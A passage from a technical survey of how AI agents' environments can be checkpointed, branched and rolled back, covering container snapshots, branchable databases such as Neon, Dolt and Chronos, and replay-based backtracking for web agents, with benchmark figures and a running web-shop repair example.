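| checkpoint-lite (CRIU with OverlayFS) | 0.42 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Virtual machine on Amazon's cloud | 353 | Not measured | Not measured |

Saving and restoring 20 states during a search would take about two hours on Amazon's virtual machines. With checkpoint-lite, a prototype by Xu and colleagues, it would take between 8 and 35 seconds if at most 2 GB of memory had changed. They consider even this too slow for rapid exploration. This seems tolerable for a small search, since each model call also takes seconds, but the delay adds up when an agent branches at every step.

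Xu and colleagues also ran Monte Carlo tree search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on selected Terminal-Bench tasks. The search's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of two fresh attempts, counting a task as solved if either attempt succeeded. This is direct but not strong evidence that returning to intermediate states can help with command-line work, because the researchers selected the tasks, two attempts are a weak baseline, and a tree search may make many more model calls.

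Their prototype later became a system that also saves the terminal session. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a project page from their lab at Columbia University, counts the shell's context, its background jobs and any activated software environment as part of a useful checkpoint. For example, an agent might set a shell variable that makes test orders use a dummy credit card. If a restore brings back the files but opens a new shell, the variable is gone, and the next test order may charge a real card. The restore has to bring back both the shell's process and the terminal device it is attached to.

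DAPLab then ran the same tree search on Terminal-Bench with three ways of saving state. It used StateFork, an interface that lets an agent switch between state-saving systems without changes to the agent.

- Docker restores only files, and with it the search did about as well as the best of 20 fresh attempts.
- Podman with CRIU restores files and memory but not the terminal session, and the search did worse.
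- Waypoint restores all three. The search matched the 20 attempts in under 10 minutes and then overtook them, whereas the 20 attempts levelled off below 30% after more than two hours.

The Docker result fits the claim that a search gains little from states it can't fully restore. But Waypoint also saves and restores faster than Podman with CRIU, so the comparison doesn't show whether completeness or speed made the difference. The Podman result suggests that restoring most of the state slowly can be worse than restoring only the files.

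### Saving only what changed

DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues presented in November 2026, builds on the finding that an average step in tree searches over SWE-bench tasks changed about 12.2% of process memory and 0.005% of the files. Saving the whole machine at each step therefore mostly copies data that hasn't changed since the last save.

For files, DeltaBox modifies OverlayFS so it can change the layers while programs run. Suppose the broken shop's files are in layer A. At the first checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes A and puts an empty writable layer, B, on top. The agent upgrades the library, and the changed files go into B. At the second checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes B and adds layer C, which receives the patch to the basket page. To return to the broken shop, DeltaBox presents A with a new empty layer on top. B still exists, so DeltaBox can later return to the upgraded shop by presenting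 A and B together. It doesn't copy unchanged files, and the switch takes 0.19 ms however far back the target checkpoint is.

A program that already has a file open may still be connected to a layer that is no longer in use. DeltaBox therefore numbers every switch and records the current number whenever the kernel looks up a file. At the next access, the kernel compares the recorded number with the current one. If they differ, it looks up the file again in the new set of layers. A write then goes to the current top layer, so it can't alter a saved checkpoint.

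To save and restore processes, DeltaBox uses fork(), with CRIU as a fallback. The worker, a program inside the sandbox that carries out the agent's actions, forks itself after finishing an action. The copy stays frozen as the checkpoint's template, and the original carries on. Meanwhile, CRIU writes the template's changed memory to disk. To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox ends the current worker and forks the template, which remains frozen for later restores. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to free memory, it rebuilds the worker from the data CRIU saved and loads each page of memory only when the worker accesses it.

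A restore follows a fixed order so that the worker never runs against the wrong files:

1. DeltaBox ends the current worker.
2. It switches to the target checkpoint's file layers and, at the same time, forks the target's template.
3. The new worker waits until both operations have finished.
4. DeltaBox sends the worker its next command.

DeltaBox similarly protects checkpoints by taking them only while the worker is idle and listing each as restorable only after completing both parts, so a crash partway through can't leave a mismatched pair. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, follows the same principle with standard tools. It freezes the container while saving processes and files, and during a rollback it restores the files before CRIU restarts the processes.

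Dong and colleagues also use checkpoints to clean up after tests. Running a project's tests leaves caches and temporary files that could affect later steps. DeltaBox saves the state before a test, records the score in the search tree, and then restores the state, which removes the leftover files.

### Is it fast enough to branch at every step?

Dong and colleagues replayed recorded searches of 30 passes, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores per search. DeltaBox took 10.83 ms to make a checkpoint, but did so while the agent was waiting for the model, so it caused no delay. A restore took 1.86 ms on average, or 9.29 ms when DeltaBox had to use the CRIU copy. E2B took 1,072 ms for a checkpoint and 425 ms for a restore. Checkpoints and restores took up 39–51% of the running time on E2B and CubeSandbox, which both use virtual machines, and 1–2% on DeltaBox.

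DeltaBox is clearly fast enough to branch at every step, but the percentages also depend on how fast the model is. At those average times, E2B would spend about 40 seconds per search on saving and restoring, which implies that the model calls and the agent's actions took only about a minute. If they had taken five minutes, saving and restoring would have taken about 12% of E2B's total time. Faster restores matter most when the model is quick and the actions are short.

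The replays show that a search finishes sooner, but not that an agent solves more tasks. They also used SWE-bench, where Wu and colleagues found that restoring files was enough for a correct result. On such tasks, saving memory mainly avoids a slow restart. Dong and colleagues tested a restore that copied the files and then rebuilt the worker by repeating its earlier actions. It took 14.2 seconds, and copying the files accounted for only 4% of that time.

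DeltaBox restores less than a whole machine. Its branches share one virtual machine's operating system, and it restores files only in the project folder it manages. If the payment library is in a system folder outside the project folder, the upgrade remains after a rollback. The 1.86 ms figure also applies only to a worker with a single thread and no child processes. When other threads or processes are running, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on CRIU, which can save them all. The shop's server would probably need this slower method.

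Memory is another limit. Each template keeps old versions of pages that its branch has since changed, and when DeltaBox kept every template, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and delete checkpoints that the search can no longer select. It can also skip checkpointing steps that only read files, which made up 77% of checkpoints, and rerun those commands if the search returns to one of them.

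DeltaBox decides which steps to skip from the text of their commands. It treats a step as read-only only if every command in it is on an approved list. But the text of a command such as `python script.py` isn't enough to tell whether it prints a number or starts a server. Crab, a system by Wu and colleagues, instead watches what the kernel does. After each step, it checks for changed files, new or ended processes, and changed memory in programs that are still running. If only files have changed, Crab saves the files and pairs them with the most recent saved processes, which are still accurate.

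Across the three agents that Wu and colleagues tested, 70–87% of steps changed nothing that needed saving, and at most 8% required saving processes. Skipping unnecessary saves matters when many agents share a machine, because they compete for its disk. With CRIU, 16 simultaneous saves of 128 MB took 1.3 seconds, and 64 simultaneous saves of 1 GB took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every step made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long. Crab kept running time within 1.9% of a run with no saving and no crashes, even though each Crab run included a crash and a recovery. Restoring the whole machine at every step is therefore practical with standard tools too, provided that the system saves processes only when they have changed.

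### What a graphical desktop adds

A desktop has far more running state than a command line. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists browser tabs, cookies, windows, the clipboard and the contents of the screen as part of that state. Its system forks a running desktop into a second container without saving it to disk and reloading it.

The first difficulty is that forking a browser's processes one by one doesn't preserve their tree, in which each parent manages its children. If process A has children B and C, calling fork() on all three makes the copy of A a child of A, the copy of B a child of B, and the copy of C a child of C. The copy of A then has no link to the copies of B and C. TClone briefly freezes the desktop, records the tree and rebuilds it in a new container with the same process numbers. These don't clash with the originals because each container numbers its processes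 separately.

The second difficulty is sharing memory, because ordinary fork() shares it only between a process and its own child. TClone adds a kernel module that lets matching processes in two containers share unchanged pages. The original desktop resumes as soon as TClone has recorded its state, and a background process writes the saved memory to disk. Each copy gets its own screen buffers from the start, because they change constantly and sharing them would save little.

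Finally, the system has to restore the windows as well. In many setups, programs run inside a container but draw their windows through a display server outside it. Restoring that container brings back the programs but not the cursor, the clipboard or the arrangement of windows, so the agent's next click may land on the wrong thing. TClone runs the display server inside the container and copies it with everything else.

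TClone created copies up to 4.9 times as fast as cloning a virtual machine and up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU. Whole tasks, including the calls to GPT-5.5, ran up to 1.9 times as fast as with virtual machine cloning and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. Making 16 copies took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 for CRIU. At over half a second per copy, TClone is fast enough for a desktop agent to try a few actions at every step, but trying many would slow the agent noticeably. Like DeltaBox's results, these cover speed but not the share of tasks solved.

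Virtual machines may compare better with containers than these figures suggest. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version of the container method with AgentENV, whose virtual machines also share unchanged memory. One desktop and its 16 copies used 10.0 GB with the container method, 12.3 GB with AgentENV and 17.8 GB with CRIU. Each extra copy needed about as much memory in AgentENV as in the container method. Most of the saving seems to come from sharing memory, which virtual machines can also do.

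TClone and DeltaBox both need a kernel module, which many company clusters and personal computers don't allow. Guo, Zhang and colleagues built TimeTravelContainer without one by extending gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel for the software running inside it. Because gVisor keeps the process tree, open files and network state in its own memory, TimeTravelContainer can copy them without help from the real kernel. They tested it on a chip-design program that takes a long time to load its data. Saving a session and loading it into a new copy took 86.5 seconds, while forking the running session took 1.03 seconds. For software like this, restarting after every rollback would take longer than many of the experiments the agent would run.

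### Fork, explore, commit

A search also has to end with a commit. Wang and Zheng propose that the operating system should handle the whole sequence from fork to commit, with fixed rules:

- **Fork.** The original state becomes read-only once the system has created branches from it.
- **Explore.** Each branch works in isolation and can create branches of its own.
- **Commit.** The first branch to commit wins. The system applies its changes to the original and invalidates the other branches, because the state they started from no longer exists.

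The part that handles files, BranchFS, has been built. It applies copy-on-write to whole files and records each deletion with a marker so that the original file doesn't reappear. Creating a branch took under 0.35 ms, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000, and committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 ms. That is fast enough to branch files at every step. BranchFS doesn't need administrator rights.

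To handle processes, Wang and Zheng propose a new Linux call, branch(), which they had not yet implemented. It would start one process per branch, optionally give each its own copy-on-write view of memory, and end the losing processes when one branch commits. The winner could take over the original's process number, so that the two appear to other software as one continuous process. Programs can already do some of this by combining existing tools, but Wang and Zheng argue that using separate steps leaves gaps. For example, a process might start a child before the system has assigned that process to a branch, and the child would then escape the cleanup.

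Letting the first commit win suits tasks with a dependable test, where any branch that passes is good enough. It would be risky for the web shop, because the library branch might pass its test order and commit while the basket page is still broken, a few seconds before the trouble-free column repair could commit. A search that compares scores has to delay committing until the judge has scored every branch. Wang and Zheng's accompanying Python library includes a best-of-N mode that does this.

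A read-only original is also awkward on a machine that other people are using. The shop's server has to keep writing logs and accepting customers' uploads while the agent searches. TClone instead leaves the original running and forks a copy for the agent. When the search ends, it can replace the original with the winning copy, which discards any changes made to the original since the fork. Alternatively, it can merge the changed files and ask a person to settle conflicts. It can't merge memory in this way, so it replaces a process's memory as a whole.

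Whole-machine restoration is therefore better suited to backtracking during a search than to deploying the result. In the web shop, the agent could try each repair in a full copy of the container, then apply only the chosen change to the real server and restart it. Testing the wider column safely would also require a branch of the hosted orders database.

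## Branching and rolling back databases

Restoring the web shop's container doesn't undo a change to its hosted orders database. But the agent can send the database commands in SQL, the standard database language, and most databases support transactions, which let the agent try a change and then discard it. Some newer databases can also fork their data. If an outside service offers neither transactions nor forks, the agent has to use compensating actions, which are further actions that counteract the earlier ones.

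### Testing the wider column in a transaction

A transaction is a group of commands whose effects the database keeps or discards together. `BEGIN` opens it, `COMMIT` makes its changes permanent and `ROLLBACK` discards them. A savepoint marks a place inside the transaction, so that the agent can undo only what came after it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the agent could test the column repair like this:

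```sql
BEGIN;
SAVEPOINT before_repair;
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN payment_ref TYPE varchar(64);
SAVEPOINT widened;
INSERT INTO orders (customer_id, payment_ref) VALUES (1, repeat('9', 40));
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT widened;
```

The third command widens the column to 64 characters, and the fifth adds a test order with a 40-character reference number to check that it fits. The last command removes the test order but leaves the column wide. The agent can now send `COMMIT` to keep the repair, or `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT before_repair` to restore the old width and try something else.

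This sequence doesn't work on every database. In MySQL, `ALTER TABLE` ends the open transaction as if the agent had sent `COMMIT`, according to Oracle's *MySQL 8.4 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 8.4*. An agent that relied on PostgreSQL's behavior to test a change would instead alter the live column permanently.

Even in PostgreSQL, the test covers only the column, not the checkout. The shop's server has its own connection to the database, and the wider column isn't visible on that connection until the agent commits. If the agent places a test order through the website, the server has to wait for the agent's transaction to end. If the agent is waiting for the order to go through before ending the transaction, neither can continue until something times out.

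### Why savepoints suit a single path

A savepoint belongs to one transaction in one session (a single connection to the database). Rolling back to a savepoint keeps it but destroys all later ones, as PostgreSQL's *ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT* explains. If the agent wants to compare widening the column with storing long numbers in a separate table, it has to undo the first repair before it can try the second from the same starting point. If the second turns out worse, the agent has to run the first repair's commands again.

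Savepoints suit depth-first search, which finishes one branch before starting the next. Best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search keep many branches open and move between them, which a single database session can't do.

Locks prevent a second session from solving the problem. PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* explains that many forms of `ALTER TABLE` take the strictest kind of lock, which stops every other session from even reading the table. Widening a column takes this lock, so the shop's customers and any second session trying a different change to the orders table would have to wait for the first session to finish. PostgreSQL normally holds the lock until the transaction ends or the agent rolls back to a savepoint from before it took the lock.

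An ordinary program might hold such a lock for a few milliseconds, but an agent that calls a model to choose its next action would hold it for seconds or minutes. The PostgreSQL documentation advises against keeping transactions open while waiting for user input, and the same reasoning applies to waiting for a model. A long transaction also forces the database to keep old row versions that it would otherwise clean up. If the connection drops, the database discards the whole transaction, including every state the search had reached.

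### How Neon and Dolt create branches

A branchable database gives each attempt its own writable version of the data, which lasts until someone deletes it. The agent could branch the orders database, widen the column there, and connect a forked copy of the shop's container to the branch. It could then place a test order through the copy's checkout while customers kept using the original database.

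Copy-on-write makes such branches practical, and *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes how different systems apply it. Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, uses the write-ahead log, in which a database records every change in order. Creating a branch marks a position in the log. The branch and its parent share the entries before that position, and each adds its own afterwards. When a query needs a block of data that isn't already in memory, Neon may have to rebuild it by replaying the relevant entries. Each active branch also gets its own computing resources, so its queries run quickly, but the branch takes time to start.

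Dolt stores its tables in a tree of data chunks and labels each chunk with a hash, a short code calculated from the contents. A branch is a pointer to the top of a tree, so creating one requires only a new pointer. When a row changes on one branch, Dolt writes new versions of the chunk that holds it and of the chunks above it, and the branch still shares the rest with the other branches. Comparing two branches is fast because Dolt can skip any part of the tree where the hashes match. However, all branches run on one server and compete for its processor and disk.

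Sharing saves less storage when a branch changes every row. In one of Ang and colleagues' tests, branches added a column to the customer table and filled it in. Neon used 4.0 GB of extra storage and Dolt used 93.1 MB, although Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. Neon's storage reports are imprecise, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

### Why merging is harder than discarding

The database discards a branch by deleting it and freeing the storage for any data that no other branch uses. Merging a branch requires combining its changes with any made to the original since the fork. For example, if customers have placed orders since the fork, replacing the live database with the agent's branch would lose those orders.

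A three-way merge compares each row in the branch and in the live database with the same row at the time of the fork. If only one side changed the row, the merge keeps that change. If both sides made different changes, a rule or a person must decide. For example, the shop might have had 10 kettles in stock at the fork. The agent's test order reduced the figure to 9 on the branch, while two customers' purchases reduced it to 8 in the live database. The correct figure is 8 because the agent's order was only a test, but it would be 7 if the order had been real. The three stored numbers are the same in both cases, so the database can't compute the correct figure from them.

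Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Git4Data*, built a system with three ways to handle such conflicts: cancel the merge, keep the live row or accept the branch's row. None of these options would produce the 7. They also point out that changes to different rows can together break a rule that neither change breaks alone. Suppose the shop must always have at least one payment method switched on. If one branch switches off cards and another switches off bank transfers, the merge finds no conflict but leaves the shop unable to take payments. Their merge also requires both versions of a table to have compatible structures, which is a problem for a repair that changes the structure.

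The shop's agent can avoid merging by deleting the branch after the test order succeeds and then running the one `ALTER TABLE` command on the live database. The command holds the lock only briefly. This is practical when the repair is a short list of commands, but less practical when the agent has corrected thousands of records one at a time.

### Columbia's benchmark

BranchBench, by Ang and colleagues at Columbia University, tests whether databases can keep up with this kind of search. At each step, a worker creates a branch, changes its data or structure, runs queries to evaluate the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. The workers run prepared SQL and no language model is involved, so the benchmark measures the database and not whether branching helps an agent solve more tasks. It has five workflows:

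- **Software development:** five workers create 20 branches each, in which they change a table's structure, fill in data and run tests.
- **Failure reproduction:** one worker creates 10 short-lived branches and replays part of the database's history in each, to find the change that caused an error.
- **Data cleaning:** ten workers create 20 branches each to compare ways of correcting bad records.
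- **Monte Carlo tree search:** ten workers create 100 branches each, in a tree up to 25 levels deep, and delete only about a tenth of them.
- **Simulation:** 1,000 workers create one branch each, make 50 changes in it and then delete it.

Ang and colleagues allowed each system two hours per workflow, and none finished all five. The table shows which workflows each system finished, or how many steps it completed where the paper gives a number.

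| System | Software development | Failure reproduction | Data cleaning | Tree search | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 25 of 100 | Finished | 26 of 200 | 33 of 1,000 | 348 of 1,000 |
| Dolt | Finished | Finished | Finished | 170 of 1,000 | Not finished |
| TigerData | Partial | Finished | 16 of 200 | Partial | Failed |
| PostgreSQL file copies | Failed | Finished | Failed | Failed | Finished |
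| PostgreSQL savepoints | Failed | Finished | Failed | Failed | Finished |

A sixth system, Xata, finished none of the workflows, partly because its operators cut off the researchers' access during the tests. Savepoints were enough for the two workflows that delete each branch right after evaluating it, which is consistent with the limits of savepoints as a search tool.

Tree search is demanding because most branches stay live while the search explores their descendants. Neon completed its first steps quickly, then stalled when it reached its limit of 20 live branches. Dolt had no such limit and kept creating branches with little overhead, but its queries slowed as branches and changes accumulated. In smaller tests that both systems could finish, Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt took up to 4,000 times as long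 as Neon to read data.

These ratios are only a rough guide. In *BranchBench*, a shorter workshop paper, Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) note that they used Neon through its cloud service but ran Dolt on their own machine, so Neon's times include network delays.

Some of Dolt's slowness was also unrelated to branching. *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026), published by Dolt's maker, DoltHub, traced one slow query to a missing optimization, without which the database checked all 150,000 rows of a table instead of using its index. A fix reduced the typical time from 1,032 ms to 1.58 ms, close to PostgreSQL's 1.50 ms. Fixes for a second query, from the simulation workflow, cut its time from 44 seconds to 4, still about 18 times as long as PostgreSQL takes.

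### Newer results

*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no tested system had completed the benchmark. By September, *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) had reported that both its own system and ordinary PostgreSQL on Btrfs, a copy-on-write filesystem, finished each of the five workflows within two hours. Chronos ran the tree search workflow 16.7 times as fast as the Btrfs setup and 6 times as fast as Doltgres, the PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt. Neon again finished only failure reproduction, this time with a limit of 25 branches.

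Chronos adds branching to existing databases by labelling each version of a row with a range of numbers. Suppose the live database has the numbers 1 to 99. A fork gives 2 to 49 to the new branch, which reads at number 2, and the live database continues from 50. A stock row labelled 1 to 99 covers both 2 and 50, so both branches can read it without a copy. If the new branch changes the row, Chronos stores the new version under 2 to 49 and keeps the old one under 1 and 50 to 99. A query only has to check whether a row's range contains the branch's current number, however deep the tree of branches is.

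The same method lets Chronos merge changes to a database, a set of files and a search index together. It writes the merged changes under numbers 51 to 99 while the live version still reads at 50, so they stay hidden. Once every store has saved its part, Chronos moves the live version to 52 and all the changes appear at once. In a test with 32 agents publishing reports, all 32 finished without exposing a half-merged result, compared with only 10 when the agents merged into each store separately.

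Chronos works only if every query to the tables it manages goes through it, and it can't enforce all of a database's own consistency rules. It's also less efficient when a branch changes the structure of a shared table, because it copies all the rows that the branch can see. Widening the shop's column would therefore make Chronos copy the whole orders table.

In September, Gou and colleagues reported that Git4Data finished its tree search workflow in 36 seconds on a database of about 47 million rows, while Dolt took 410 seconds. But they used five workers with 20 steps each, a tenth of the steps in Columbia's version, so the result doesn't show that Git4Data could finish that version. Git4Data did finish the simulation with 1,000 workers, in 400 seconds, while Dolt timed out after two hours.

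Current agents rarely need close to 1,000 branches. Koh and colleagues' search examined at most 20 states per task, about as many live branches as Neon allowed. DAP Lab, the Columbia group behind the benchmark, acknowledges that today's applications don't yet reach these databases' limits. Time spent on model calls also limits the benefit of faster branching. When Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues replayed recorded agent tasks, Chronos ran the tool calls 5.6 times as fast as a combination of existing systems, but completed whole tasks, including the model's time, only 1.4 times as fast. For the three repairs in the web shop, connecting the test checkout to a branch reliably matters more than creating the branch quickly.

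### What a database rollback leaves behind

Some effects inside a database survive a rollback by design. PostgreSQL commonly numbers new rows with a sequence, a counter that gives each session a different value. PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* warns that the counter doesn't reuse a number when a transaction fails, because other sessions would otherwise have to wait to find out whether the number was free. If the agent rolls back a test order numbered 1001, the next customer's order gets 1002. The gap is usually harmless, unless the shop's accountants require unbroken invoice numbers. If the agent resets the counter with `setval`, other sessions see the new value immediately, and a rollback doesn't restore the old one.

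Conversely, if the database crashes before the transaction commits, the counter may return to its earlier value and issue the same number again. PostgreSQL's documentation therefore advises developers to commit before using a number outside the database. If an agent emailed a customer about order 1001 before committing and the database then crashed, someone else's order could get the same number.

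Advisory locks, which programs use to coordinate with each other, can also outlast a rollback. For example, a shop might use one to prevent two copies of its nightly billing job from running at once. If the agent takes the lock for its whole session while testing that job and then rolls back, PostgreSQL still holds the lock, and the real job can't start until the agent releases it or disconnects.

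Triggers can cause effects that the database cannot undo. A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically when data changes, and some databases let triggers call outside services. If a trigger on the orders table sends a warehouse a shipping request for each new order, rolling back a test order removes the row but doesn't cancel the request. A full database branch may copy the trigger along with the warehouse's real address. Three branches with one test order each could then send three shipping requests, even though they share no writable data. The operator has to disable such triggers on a branch, or point them at a test service, before the agent starts its search.

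## The case for rebuilding web states by replay

An agent using someone else's website can snapshot its own browser, but it can't snapshot the site's server or branch the database that holds accounts, baskets and orders. Many builders of web agents therefore argue that an agent has to go back the way a visitor would, by opening an earlier page and repeating its actions there.

Suppose that, before changing anything in the web shop, the agent checks the payment company's online dashboard for a setting to shorten the reference numbers. It opens the settings page, switches from test payments to live payments, and types "reference" into a search box. None of the results looks useful, so it moves on. If it later goes back to try one of them, it needs the settings page with live payments selected and "reference" in the search box.

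### Why the back button isn't enough

Using the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so Koh and colleagues return to an earlier state by resetting the site and repeating the agent's actions. If the scroll position is lost, an agent that sees only the visible part of a page may no longer see the button it meant to click.

Reopening the page's address has the same weakness. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, typed drafts into test forms in Chromium, Firefox and Safari and then reopened the address. Ordinary text boxes came back empty in all three browsers unless the page had saved the draft in local storage. Restoring the closed tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor was lost in every case.

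For some purposes these losses don't matter. *SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) maps a website with a depth-first crawler that backtracks by closing any new tabs and going back. The map ignores superficial differences between versions of a page, so it doesn't need the exact scroll position.

An agent can also leave a page open in one tab and explore in another, which preserves the first page's text but does not isolate the tabs from each other. *Web$hell* (2026) describes a browsing interface in which tabs share the session's cookies and local storage, so an agent that logs out in one tab is likely to be logged out in the other.

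### What replay costs

Take a full tree in which the agent tries b = 3 actions from every state, to a depth of 4. It has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 states below the root. With a snapshot of every state, the agent performs one action to reach each new state, or 120 in total. With replay, a state at depth k takes k actions from the start, and there are bᵏ such states:

Σ k · bᵏ = 3×1 + 9×2 + 27×3 + 81×4 = 426

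This is about 3.6 times as many actions, and the deepest level accounts for 324 of them. The calculation assumes that the agent starts from a fresh reset for each of the 120 states, even when the next one is a single click away. If the agent follows each path to its end before resetting, it needs only 81 replays of four actions each to reach every state, so the total falls to 81 × 4 = 324. A best-first search saves fewer actions this way because it often leaves a path halfway. These totals don't include the time that resets or snapshots take.

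Side effects add up in the same way. In this tree, the agent performs each of the three first actions 40 times if it resets for every state, and 27 times if it follows each path to its end. If one of those actions adds a kettle to a basket, a tester who hosts the site can empty the basket between attempts by resetting the server. On a live site, restarting only returns the agent to the first page, so each attempt adds another kettle.

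An agent can sometimes load a page's address instead of replaying the actions that led to it. If every page had an address that fully rebuilt it, the agent could explore the whole tree with 120 actions and 80 jumps, one from the end of each path to the start of the next. Real addresses capture varying amounts of a page's state, and web agents differ in how they handle the rest.

### Returning by address

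*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents WebRollback, a system that returns to earlier pages using only their addresses. It records the address at every step. After each action, the model judges the new page and decides whether to continue or go back. If it goes back, it picks any earlier page from a list, and the browser loads that page's address without repeating any actions. In the payment dashboard, WebRollback would reopen the settings page, but the search box would probably be empty and the page might show test payments again. The model can see this and redo the missing steps, but they count towards its limit of 16 steps.

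Letting the model decide when to return is meant to reduce switching between branches. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-first search often abandons a good path because a page halfway to the goal may show no sign of progress and so score low. They compared the approaches on Mind2Web-Live and WebVoyager, two sets of tasks on real public websites. The table gives the share of tasks solved, graded by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs, and the average number of returns per task.

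| Model and test | No rollback | Best-first search | WebRollback | Returns, best-first | Returns, WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 4.3 | 2.1 |

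WebRollback solved the most tasks in every row and returned less often than best-first search. Some of its leads are no larger than the variation between runs, and best-first search earned more partial credit on Mind2Web-Live with both models. The results still suggest that simply loading an earlier address can help on live sites, at least when the agent is mainly looking for information. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't reverse lasting changes.

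*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines saved addresses with replay. To return to an earlier state, it loads the nearest saved address on the way to that state and repeats only the actions after that point. In the dashboard, it would open the settings page, select live payments and type "reference" again. This restores more than WebRollback does and repeats less than a full replay, as long as the page responds as it did the first time.

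With GPT-4o, Branch-and-Browse solved 35.8% of WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' search, and its successful attempts took an average of 12.4 minutes rather than 20.8. Replay from the nearest address explains little of either gain. When He and colleagues switched it off, the average time rose only slightly, because model calls take up most of the running time. Background reasoning, which evaluates unexplored pages while the main search continues and opens some promising links in advance, saved more time. The system also divides each task into subtasks and remembers what it has tried on each page. With that memory but no branching, it still solved 23.9% of tasks.

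Repeating fewer actions may therefore matter more for reliability than for speed. If each repeated action had a 2% chance of producing a different result, a four-action replay would go wrong about 8% of the time.

### Rehearsing the return

*WebOperator*, from December 2025, tries to detect a failed return to an earlier state before the agent acts on it. It divides what an agent can change into temporary state, such as page elements, scroll position and open tabs, and persistent state, such as server data, cookies and local storage. Replay can rebuild only the temporary part. Cookies count as persistent even though they are on the agent's own machine, so the division is not the same as local versus remote state.

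To return to an earlier state, WebOperator follows these steps:

1. It finds the nearest checkpoint on the way to that state. Here a checkpoint is not a saved copy but a page that looks the same after a refresh and has a different address from the page before it.
2. It opens the checkpoint's address in a new tab, leaving the current tab alone.
3. It repeats the remaining actions there, comparing the page with the version it recorded on the first visit.
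4. If something important doesn't match, it closes the new tab, gives up on that branch's next action and chooses another. If everything matches, it closes the old tabs and continues in the new one.

When WebOperator returns to an earlier state, it looks for the element that the agent used there, such as the dashboard's search box. It checks that the element has the same label, value and other properties, and that the surrounding part of the page has the same structure. It doesn't require the whole page to be identical, because advertisements and timestamps change constantly and most returns would fail. However, it can miss a relevant change elsewhere on the page.

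Rehearsing in a new tab protects the current tab but not the server. Both tabs use the same login, so if a repeated action places an order, the order is real even if WebOperator then closes the new tab. Returning to a checkpoint's address also may not restore the page's earlier contents. A basket page may have its own address and look the same after a refresh, but when the agent returns, it shows the basket's current contents. Rehearsal is therefore safe only if WebOperator can avoid repeating actions that change persistent state.

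### Postponing actions that change the server

Evidence from automated website testing supports treating these actions differently. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally et al., 2026) describes a system that writes test scripts and backtracks when a step keeps failing. Backtracking let the script continue successfully in 90% of cases involving scrolling and 88% of those involving navigation clicks, but only 41% of those involving submitting or confirming a form. These figures measure whether the script recovered, not whether the site returned to exactly the same state.

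WebOperator calls an action destructive if it changes persistent state, even harmlessly, and avoids trying such actions just to compare them. It scores candidate actions before performing any, whereas Koh and colleagues' search performs every candidate and then scores the resulting pages. A model lists the task's subgoals and estimates how far each proposed action would advance them. If several proposals amount to the same action, the program adds their scores, so two versions of a click that score 0.4 each outrank a different action that scores 0.5. The agent then performs only the selected action. This reduces unwanted changes, but the agent has to choose before it sees what an action does, which removes part of the reason for searching in the real environment.

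The program generally tries safe actions first. It considers a destructive one when no safe actions remain, when more than one destructive action is waiting, or when the list of waiting actions exceeds its limit. In the WebArena tests, the limit was four and each step could add three actions. The list could therefore overflow at the second step, so destructive actions may be delayed only briefly.

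After the agent performs a destructive action, WebOperator makes the current state the new root of the tree. It discards all waiting actions and doesn't return to any earlier state. Suppose the agent changes the reference format in the payment dashboard and saves it. The earlier pages in the tree came from a dashboard with the old format, so their scores may no longer apply. Starting a new tree prevents the agent from relying on them, but it doesn't undo the change. If the new format causes another problem, the agent has to correct it from the current state.

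### Guessing which actions are destructive

WebOperator tests for destructive actions twice. Before an action, it checks the page element the agent is about to use. It flags text entries that end with the Enter key and most button clicks, but not links or buttons with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh". It flags nothing if the user isn't logged in, which is risky on a shop that accepts orders from guests.

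After the action, WebOperator checks which requests the browser sent to the server. As thoughtbot explains, clicking a link normally sends a GET request, which asks for information, while submitting a form often sends a POST request, which passes information to the server. WebOperator treats GET requests as harmless, and POST and the less common PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests as evidence of a lasting change.

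Only about 37% of the actions that the first test flagged beforehand also met the second test. A false alarm from the first test does little harm because it only postpones an action, and WebOperator starts a new tree only after the second test confirms the change. But the 37% figure doesn't measure how many destructive actions the first test missed, and it is only as accurate as the second test.

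That second test can be wrong in both directions:

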